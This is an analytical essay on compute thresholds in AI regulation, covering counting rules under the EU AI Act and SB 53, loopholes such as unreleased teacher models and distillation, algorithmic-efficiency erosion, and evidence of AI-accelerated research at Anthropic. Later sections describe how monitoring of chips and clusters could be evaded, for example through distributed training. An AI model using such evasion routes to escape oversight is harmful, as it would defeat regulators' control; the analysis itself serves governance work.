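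Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", and the Commission doesn't count the compute that trained the teacher. It also leaves out the training of reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning. But if a developer merges the weights (the trained parameter values) of several models, or starts from the weights of an existing one, the compute behind those weights counts. If the aim is to track capability, it is hard to justify counting an old model's training compute when a developer reuses its weights but not when the developer trains a new model to imitate its outputs.

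Fine-tuning by the original developer counts toward a model's training compute, because the European Commission treats everything a provider does after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's life. If the invented developer made its successor by training its current model for another 3×10^25 FLOP, the total would be 6×10^25 FLOP, but the Commission would not consider the result a new model. A rule that limits new models would therefore not cover this successor if it used the Commission's definition.

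Under the European Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties for its changes, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the invented developer's current model, a third is 10^25 FLOP. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The one-third threshold is relative to the original compute because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one. Few modifications were that large in 2025, and the Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it expects the rule to apply only in exceptional circumstances.

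California's SB 53 has a much shorter list. It counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The statute has no rules for counting synthetic data, abandoned runs or teacher models.

Together these choices can move a model across a threshold. Suppose the invented developer's current model has 250 billion active parameters and wrote 12 trillion tokens of training text for the successor, of which the developer kept 3 trillion. At two operations per parameter per token, the writing took 6×10^24 FLOP. Suppose also that the developer abandoned a first attempt after ten days, which cost another 6×10^24. Here is what different accountants would report for the same successor:

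| What the accountant includes | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 4.5×10^25 |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 6.0×10^25 |
| Plus all the synthetic text, as the European Commission requires | 6.6×10^25 |
| Plus the training of the model that wrote it | 9.6×10^25 |
| Plus the abandoned run | 1.02×10^26 |

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler recommend counting pre-training alone, as in the first row, for three reasons. First, the scaling laws that link compute to performance describe pre-training. Second, developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recounting each time would be a burden. Third, fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the most they knew of for a large model was 14%. The third reason was sound in 2024, but it doesn't hold for the invented successor, whose reinforcement learning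 takes a third as much compute as its pre-training.

They also think the exact method matters little when the compute used in training runs grows fourfold every year. That's fair for plotting a trend, but the method matters for a legal threshold because a developer is either above it or not, and the accounts in the table differ by more than a factor of two.

Heim and Koessler argue mainly by comparing AI with other fields in which regulators screen first and examine later. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant passes a set level before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Both thresholds are quick to check and let the regulator ignore most cases, although neither measures harm. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute can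 serve as a similar screen because it tracks risk, rises with the developer's budget, and is easy to measure, available before training, hard to evade, and verifiable by outsiders.

Some of these premises are stronger than others. A developer can know how much compute a run will use before training if it keeps to its plan, but it can extend reinforcement learning after seeing good results, which is why the EU requires monitoring as well as a forecast. The link between compute and budgets weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys on machine learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $19 million in 2028, which much smaller companies could afford. Distillation also breaks the link, because a very rich company can use it to produce a strong model with a cheap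 final run.

The premise that compute tracks risk has drawn the most criticism. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, and that today's thresholds may soon be obsolete. She points to improvements that thresholds don't capture because they greatly raise a model's performance without adding to its training compute. Heim and Koessler themselves report some evidence against the link. On certain tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, though performance sometimes improved again at still larger scale. In other cases, ability jumped suddenly while prediction error fell smoothly.

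Defenders of compute thresholds reply that Hooker judges compute by a standard that a first filter doesn't have to meet, and that the alternatives are harder to measure in time. Capability tests need a trained model, and testers find it very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Risk estimates rely on expert judgement, which has little track record in this area. Parameters are easy to count, but a mixture-of-experts design can increase their number without making the model more capable. This reply works for a duty to notify, which needs some figure before training starts, but it doesn't show that the figure is good enough for stopping a run.

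Heim and Koessler also expected any weakening of the link to be gradual, and doubted that post-training could make a model more capable than others pre-trained with many times as much compute. Evidence from the next year suggests they were too confident.

### When equal totals hide unequal models

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of total training compute, so a simple sum worked reasonably well. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter identified three problems that have since arisen with this method.

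The capability gained from a given amount of compute depends on the stage of training. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that probably started from GPT-4o and was then trained to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI thinks that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

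That comparison mixes two effects, because o1-high also uses more compute when it answers. In another example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1-Zero model went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Both examples come from subjects where a computer can check the answers. This kind of training works best in those subjects, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

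A smaller developer that spends 8×10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 1.6×10^24 on reinforcement learning, the same proportion as DeepSeek, would use 9.6×10^24 in total and stay just under the EU's threshold. A rival that spends 1.1×10^25 on pre-training alone would exceed the threshold, even though its model may well be weaker. The one-third rule has a similar gap, because a company could give someone else's model as much extra training as R1-Zero received and still not count as the model's provider.

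One possible fix is a weighted sum that counts each operation of reinforcement learning as several of pre-training, but nobody knows the right weight, and it probably depends on how good the underlying model already is. According to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Growth that fast can't last long once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of a developer's budget, but it could still raise reinforcement learning compute from a tenth of pre-training compute to an equal amount within half a year.

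The second problem is that some compute is never counted. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as the pre-training budget, which Epoch AI regards as an extreme case. The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but Biden's executive order did not. The European Commission does not count compute used to train reward models, although OpenAI's researchers gave theirs part of the credit for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

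The third problem is that a model can become more capable after training with no extra training compute. A model with a web browser or a coding environment can do much more than the same model alone. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a general model a far better programmer by giving it tools and access to files. A developer can also let a model think for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt.

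Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) report in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can substitute for about 100 times more training compute. Beyond that, most abilities stop improving, but in mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the usual compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. On one mathematics benchmark, making ten times as many attempts helped as much as using five times more training compute.

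If that last ratio held at smaller scale, the hypothetical developer could make its current model match the successor's doubled compute by allowing about 2.7 times as many attempts per problem. This would cost too much for a popular chatbot, but it might be worth the cost for a few thousand agents doing AI research inside the company, and a regulator could not prevent it by blocking the successor's training run. However, the developer would need a reliable way to recognise the best attempt, and much research cannot be graded automatically.

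### Gaps in the drafting

A count can also be too low because lawmakers left something out of the definition. Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques that developers use for ordinary engineering reasons and propose a legal remedy for each. Their analysis covers the Biden order, the AI Act and California's vetoed SB 1047.

| Technique | Training compute it can save | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
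| Heavy fine-tuning of an existing model | Varies | Add fine-tuning to the total once it passes 15% of the original training compute |
| Reusing a model as a teacher | Up to 90% | Cover the student if its teacher is above the threshold, or make the student's threshold ten times lower |
| Expanding a small trained model into a larger one | 20–76% | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth for such models |
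| Extra computation at the time of use | About 99% | Convert the extra into equivalent training compute and add it |

The 15% figure comes from a scaling law for language models, under which 14.4% more compute lowers prediction error by 2%, about the smallest improvement distinguishable from random variation. A lower figure would catch much harmless work, since one website alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Under the same law, the compute increase in the Commission's one-third rule lowers error by about 4%. Both calculations treat fine-tuning as additional pre-training. R1-Zero is a counterexample, and Pistillo and Villalobos cite another method that produced large gains using 0.1 to 1% of the pre-training compute.

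Later rules partly close these gaps. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the Commission adds the compute used to train any weights that a developer starts from. When a developer expands a small model into a larger one, the Commission's count therefore includes the small model's training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute that expansion saves.

In Europe, a developer can still use a teacher model to keep a student model under the threshold, because the Commission chose not to count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student trained with less compute than the threshold. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, so the Act might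 not cover the teacher either. This is the worst case for a rule about successors, because the teacher is the stronger model and can help build the next one. SB 53, by contrast, covers unreleased models.

Of the two remedies Pistillo and Villalobos propose, covering every student of a large teacher is better. The other, lowering the threshold tenfold, is based on the largest savings in the range and would also cover many students that gained much less. In the distillation experiments they plot, the best students needed 60% less compute than ordinary models of equal performance, a 2.5-fold saving.

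Pistillo and Villalobos's remedy for computation at the time of use would be difficult to apply before training. A regulator reading a training plan can't know how much computation the finished model will use on each question, and the developer can change that setting at any time. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves doubt that authorities could apply the remedy to mathematics and coding, where the possible savings are so large that authorities would have to monitor hundreds of smaller models.

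### How outsiders could check a total

Anyone can estimate a model's training compute if its developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data, or the hardware time used. The European Commission did so for eight small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5×10^22 FLOP by the parameter method. For another, the developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 use, which gives 6.5×10^23 FLOP by the hardware method, assuming 50% utilisation. Developers of the largest models rarely publish either set of figures.

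The hardware method makes some outside checking possible. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it can measure how busy they were. An inspector could then compare the customer's declared training compute with the capacity of the chips.

Suppose the invented developer declares 6×10^25 FLOP, but its cloud company recorded 30,000 H100s running for 100 days. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.03×10^26 operations, so the inspector has to account for a gap of roughly 4×10^25. The developer may have used that capacity for safety tests, abandoned experiments or paying customers, none of which the Commission counts. It may also have trained another model. Chip records therefore give only an upper limit on training compute, and the inspector needs the developer's job logs to arrive at a lower figure. If a developer uses its own data centre, there is no cloud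 company to report on it, and if it divides the work among several providers, each has records of only part of the total.

*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, treats undeclared training runs as a separate challenge from checking declared ones. This is sensible, because an inspector looking for an undeclared run has no claim to test and must first notice chips whose use is unexplained.

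### Above, at or below the frontier

Heim and Koessler group possible thresholds by their distance from the frontier, meaning the largest existing models. In mid-2024, the frontier was between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

A threshold above the frontier covers only models larger than any before. These are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen, and there are few of them, so false positives are rare and a regulator can examine each one closely. However, it misses models of familiar size that become dangerous through better post-training. Biden's order set such a threshold at 10^26. A threshold at the frontier, such as the EU's 10^25 when the Act passed, also covers the most advanced existing models, so authorities can check companies' claims that these are safe. A threshold below the frontier gives the widest margin of safety but produces the most paperwork about models that turn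 out to be harmless.

Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about a factor of ten to allow for future post-training. A regulator worried about what models trained with 10^26 FLOP can do today would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The buffer reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and it has to be large if reinforcement learning keeps improving as quickly as Epoch AI's examples suggest.

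The number of false positives from a low threshold depends on how many developers can reach it. In July 2024, only one model available in the EU had an official figure above 10^25, though outside estimates put a few others there. By the end of that year, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 worldwide. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that there would be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The EU's threshold began at the frontier and is ending up below it, though nobody decided that it should. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

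Notifications for 300 models might be manageable, but fully evaluating that many would probably leave testers too little time for the handful at the frontier. A threshold that is too low can therefore also let dangerous models go without adequate testing. Requiring permission to train would delay all 300 models, most of them weaker than those already on sale.

A threshold of 5×10^25 would fall between the invented developer's two models and cover only the successor, unlike 10^25 or 10^26. But Heim and Koessler's method counts only pre-training, which puts the successor at 4.5×10^25, below the threshold. Under the Commission's 30% margin, a developer with a true total of 6×10^25 could also report 4.9×10^25 in good faith. A threshold meant to separate one generation from the next therefore needs its own counting rules and a margin of error smaller than the gap between the two models.

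## How better algorithms erode a fixed compute threshold

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date even with perfect counting rules, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. They improve the architecture, clean the data, tune the training procedure or add a better reinforcement learning stage.

### The arithmetic of erosion

Suppose a capability takes C0 FLOP to reach today and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, the same capability takes

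C(t) = C0 / g^t

If g is 3, an ability that costs 10^26 FLOP today will cost 3.3×10^25 in a year and 1.1×10^25 in two. The threshold is ten times too high once a developer can get the capability that lawmakers had in mind with a tenth of the compute they wrote down. That happens when g^t reaches 10, which takes

t = ln 10 / ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies both formulas to four rates that span the published estimates.

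| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | FLOP needed in a year for what takes 10^26 today | Time until the threshold is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3×10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7×10^25 | 15 months |
| 16 | 6.3×10^24 | 10 months |
| 60 | 1.7×10^24 | 7 months |

By December 2026, better algorithms had been eroding the 10^26 FLOP threshold, first set in Biden's 2023 order, for a little over three years. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, the compute needed for a given capability fell about 32-fold in that time, and a run of 3×10^24 FLOP would now produce what 10^26 would have produced then. At 6× a year, the fall is about 290-fold. Nobody can check this against a real model from 2023, because no public model was trained with that much compute.

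Effective compute applies the same arithmetic in reverse, multiplying a model's raw compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. With a reference date one year back, the hypothetical successor's 6×10^25 FLOP becomes 1.8×10^26 if efficiency grows 3× a year, or 3.6×10^26 if it grows 6×. A developer would have needed that many operations a year earlier to train an equally capable model. If the developer's current model is a year old, its successor uses only twice as much raw compute but six or twelve times as much effective compute.

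An early draft of California's SB 1047 covered any model likely to match one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which in substance set a threshold in effective compute. Such a threshold is difficult to apply because engineers can count operations but have to estimate g.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability at between 3× and 60×. This range is too wide for setting a legal figure. After two years, a regulator using the low estimate would lower a threshold of 10^26 operations to about 10^25, while one using the high estimate would lower it to about 3×10^22.

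The low end comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which analysed more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predicted text from standard collections. The paper fitted scaling laws that allowed for improvement over time and found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is equivalent to 2.8× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 5.3×, so a threshold would take between 17 months and almost four years to become ten times too high. The data end before reasoning models appeared, and text prediction doesn't measure what post-training adds.

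*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also worked on, estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark scores instead. It places many benchmarks on a single scale, so models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Its estimate is higher than the one from 2024 but broadly consistent with it.

The high-end estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in December 2025 that the compute developers need to match an existing capability might fall by a factor of 60 each year.

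Earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations on small models and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other publications that the remaining innovations added less than another tenfold. The combined gain is less than 100-fold, or about 1.5× a year at most.

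Much of the missing gain depended on scale. The largest part came from the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with training compute. After allowing for this, Gundlach's team could account for a 6,930-fold gain. A developer with a small cluster therefore saw much slower progress over those years than the headline figure suggests.

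### Why the estimates disagree

Matching last year's best model is easier than advancing the frontier. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is achievable, can read what others have published, and, unlike a developer at the frontier, can train on a stronger model's outputs. Most compute counts leave out the compute used for the stronger model, so a study of catch-up progress may attribute to better algorithms some gains that came partly from another developer's compute.

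An estimate of 60× could therefore be roughly right for followers even if the frontier moves at 3× or 6×. Applying it to the invented successor would give an effective compute of 3.6×10^27 FLOP relative to the previous year, but the catch-up estimate doesn't show that a new frontier model gains that much.

The compute saved by a better algorithm can also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of a mixture-of-experts design that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of four at 10^25. He made up these numbers, like all the figures in his essay, but they illustrate why there may be no single g for all sizes of training run.

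Davidson then describes how he thinks AI companies measure their progress. Suppose a company trained its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and its next with 3×10^25 in 2026. Its engineers use the scaling curve for the 2025 methods to find how much compute those methods would have needed to match the new model. If the answer is 10^26 FLOP, the gain is 10^26 divided by 3×10^25, or about 3.3×. This figure includes the benefit of running the new methods at a larger scale.

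To remove that benefit, the company would train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 FLOP, then work out how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. In Davidson's example they would need 2.5×10^25 FLOP, so the gain falls to 2.5×.

The second calculation suits his purpose, which is to find out whether AI research could keep accelerating itself with a fixed supply of chips. A regulator needs a third calculation, of how few operations the 2026 methods need to match the old model's performance. If the new methods' advantage grows with scale, this calculation gives the smallest efficiency gain of the three, because it applies those methods at less than 10^25 FLOP. A law that adjusts its threshold by "the gain in algorithmic efficiency" without specifying the calculation could therefore lower it too far.

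Davidson expects the bias to be small, because he guesses that companies measure their gains every few months, and training compute doesn't grow much in that time. He wants the companies to publish data that would show whether he is right.

### Followers and leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model of a given capability. The performance effect is that each actor can train a better model with the compute it already has. Because the largest investors also benefit from greater efficiency, they tend to discover new capabilities first and stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

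Suppose a smaller rival of the invented developer can afford 6×10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the successor's compute. If neither budget grows and both use the same methods, which become 3× more efficient each year, the rival matches the successor after 25 months. If both budgets also grow fourfold a year, the rival needs about 11 months. In both cases, the developer's effective compute also grows tenfold in that time, so the rival never overtakes it.

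The access effect matters most for a rule meant to stop the spread of an existing ability, such as help with building a biological weapon. A rule about successors is aimed mainly at whoever will reach the next level first, so the performance effect matters more. This helps compute thresholds somewhat, because a fixed threshold still covers the leading developers as long as they keep using more compute, even though it misses many followers.

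A leading developer can also improve its models without using more compute, and a ban on training above a fixed threshold gives it a strong reason to do so. Suppose the law caps training at 10^26 FLOP and a developer stops just below the cap. Without the cap, its compute would have grown fourfold a year and its efficiency threefold, so its effective compute would have grown twelvefold. Under the cap, its effective compute grows only threefold a year, through efficiency alone.

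If capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, the cap reduces the pace of progress to 44% of what it would have been. If algorithms improve 6× a year, the figure is 56%, because a compute cap slows successor models less when algorithms improve faster.

The true slowdown would probably be somewhat larger. Methods that help only in bigger runs lose part of their value when runs can't get bigger, as Davidson describes. But a cap on the final training run doesn't limit the experiments researchers run to find better methods.

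The leaders' advantage also depends on what drives progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), a working draft written just after the first reasoning models appeared, notes that nearly every major AI regulation then in force or in draft was based on the assumption that larger pre-training runs were the main source of new capabilities. If gains come instead from stages of training that use less compute, more developers may be able to reach the frontier.

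### Models that stayed below the line

The most direct evidence of erosion at the frontier is a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in early December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He gave no totals for individual models, and nobody outside the company has audited his statement. Anthropic has also proposed lowering the threshold.

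It does fit with what Anthropic told the programmer Simon Willison in March 2025, which was that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. If McCandlish is right, many of them were still too small to cross California's threshold nearly two years later.

If so, SB 53 did not require a transparency report for most of these models, though a single model above the law's compute threshold would still give Anthropic company-wide duties. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could cover every model McCandlish had in mind.

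Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on the rule for counting compute, and there is some reason not to rely on a company's own account. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and judged that the public one understated how much development was accelerating.

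OpenAI's GPT-5 even moved away from the threshold, since Epoch AI estimates that it used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, which had been received with disappointment a few months earlier. According to Transformer, each earlier GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training.

Better methods explain only part of this. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for three months. That would have tied up about half the company's chips while it also had to serve customers and run experiments. Meanwhile, researchers had found ways to get more performance from the same compute. A chip shortage ends when new data centres open, so Epoch AI's researchers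 expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. The more efficient methods will still be available, so OpenAI can use them in the larger run too.

OpenAI's own measurements also suggest this. The company published the perplexity of its models in November 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the chart as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. He also sees a large improvement in pre-training from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test the models on.

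Anthropic then published its own curve, of pre-training loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pre-training loss measures the same thing as perplexity on a different scale, and Kaplan noted that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Loss can fall because a developer used more compute or better methods, so outsiders can work out g from such a curve only if they also know how much compute went into each model.

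### Whether AI research speeds the erosion

The times in the table are calculated with a constant g. If AI systems do much of the research that produces better algorithms, g could rise from year to year, and those times would be too long.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company from August to October with access to internal data. The data included the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to the passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

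METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress has sped up about twofold, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

For a compute threshold, the cause of the current speed-up matters as much as its size. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but stressed how uncertain this is, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). If compute was growing no faster than before, each operation must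 have been yielding more capability.

A rough calculation shows what that could mean for g. It again assumes that compute grew fourfold and efficiency threefold a year, so effective compute grew twelvefold, and that each point on the index takes the same multiple of effective compute. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace then requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 12^1.9, or about 112, a year. If compute still grows fourfold, efficiency must grow about 28-fold. At that rate, a threshold becomes ten times too high in about eight months instead of 25.

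The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If the acceleration is 1.3, g is about 6, which is within the normal range of estimates. If it is 3, g exceeds 400, and it is more plausible that the index has stopped tracking effective compute than that g is really that high. Even the middle figure is probably too high, because the index also rises when a model uses more compute to answer each question, which doesn't reduce the compute needed to train it.

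METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. Under the same assumptions as before, an estimate of 1.4 gives a g of about 8.

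Other possible explanations for the acceleration don't involve AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the speed-up to around the time reasoning models arrived. Developers were then scaling up reinforcement learning and letting models use more compute per answer, so a new way of training may be the cause. One of the paper's four measures, based on a coding test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on those conditions.

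Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers whether Anthropic's Mythos model made an unusually large jump in spring 2026 simply because the company had been behind and caught up. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests a much larger model and an unusual increase in training compute. Such an increase brings future progress forward, but a company can't repeat it at the same rate. Todd doubts that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as productive.

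METR's later evidence weakens the compute explanation, at least for the whole period since October 2025. Its data included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. As thezvi points out, the public models alone could still be read as showing one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that reading fits poorly once the unreleased models are included.

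How AI contributes also affects how long the acceleration might last. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR saw no clear shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of these bottlenecks several times during the work and is not confident in this conclusion. Researchers who use AI as an assistant still choose the experiments and interpret the results. If AI takes over those steps too, the yearly gain could rise again.

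The public can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. McCandlish defended the redactions for the same reason but accepted that they make METR's work harder to verify. The argument is reasonable from a company's point of view, and even from a safety one. But it means the number a regulator needs to update a threshold is among those developers most want to keep secret.

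A slide from Anthropic's presentation to investors gives a limited view of this. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) describes the slide, which plots the company's "pre-training compute multiplier" for code from July 2024 to October 2026. Tom Brown, another co-founder, said in the accompanying video that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers accumulate. The multiplier is therefore the same quantity as g^t.

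The chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, so a constant g would give a straight line. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, thinks the curve bends upwards and says the company could already retrain Mythos with a fraction of the original compute. But the axis has no numbers, and according to a footnote, the positions of the points are approximate and illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT therefore thinks the chart has no content, while a former Anthropic employee considers the footnote routine legal wording. One website couldn't independently confirm where the slide came from. The chart is weak evidence that g is rising, and it doesn't show how large g is.

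In a personal comment that thezvi quotes, a METR staff member who writes as Tenobrus prefers perplexity to compute as a measure for pacing, because a very large part of the acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

### When dangerous training fits on a small cluster

A regulator can lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but this works only while it can still find the training runs. Barnett considers a regime in which states prohibit training above a compute threshold and move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. Better algorithms first make it possible to train dangerous models below the threshold on monitored chips, which the regulator can fix by lowering the threshold. Later they make it possible to train such models on clusters too small to be monitored, and lowering the threshold then has no effect unless inspectors also monitor smaller clusters.

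By the counting formulas, a cluster of 100 H100 chips running for a year at 40% utilisation performs about 1.25×10^24 operations, a forty-eighth of the invented successor's total. If the erosion formula holds, such a cluster could train a model equal to the successor after about three and a half years with algorithms improving 3× a year, a little over two years at 6×, and less than a year at 60×. A single H100 could do the same about four years later at the slowest of these rates. Barnett thinks governance based on compute would probably become infeasible in the extreme case where someone can train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics chip.

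These times may be too short for small clusters, since methods that bring gains only at large scale would help them least. But the owner of a small cluster can distil a stronger model if one is available, which is one reason catch-up estimates are so high.

If crossing the threshold only triggers a duty to notify, leading developers train the successor first, and authorities have perhaps two or three years to learn what it can do before a small cluster can reproduce it. If it triggers a ban and the leaders obey, authorities have no lawfully trained model to learn from, and the first developer to reach the capability could be one that no regulator is watching.

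Better algorithms erode thresholds for clusters as well as for models. Biden's executive order also asked cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this condition along with a minimum network speed. About 101,000 H100s reach 10^20 operations per second at peak speed. The 17,500 chips in the earlier example would fall well below that, yet they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 167 days at 40% utilisation.

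Monitoring smaller clusters is possible but increasingly intrusive. Software that looks at power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud environments, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Its accuracy drops when a developer splits training across several providers. Meters built into chips could count operations wherever the chips were, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Even on the shorter estimate of five and a half years in total, algorithms that became 3× more efficient each year would reduce the compute needed for a given capability about 400-fold before the meters were widely deployed.

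A developer can also train a model across many small clusters connected over the internet. To counter this distributed training, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though he concedes that a competent adversary might evade the last measure. These measures have a fair chance of working now because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere keeps growing.

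The remaining option is to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett argues that governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a published method. Inspectors could track the relatively small group of people able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly about their work, except for any who moved to a country that refused to cooperate. Such controls would be far more intrusive than counting the operations used in training, and they would also restrict research with harmless uses.

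Compute thresholds would also become much less effective once AI systems can do AI research. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. A developer that already had such a model could keep improving its algorithms without starting another large training run. Deleting the model wouldn't reassure other governments, because the weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte and nobody can prove that no copy remains. Barnett therefore wants any limit to apply before anyone builds a model that can automate AI research, even if that model would pose no direct danger.

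## Ways to keep a compute threshold current

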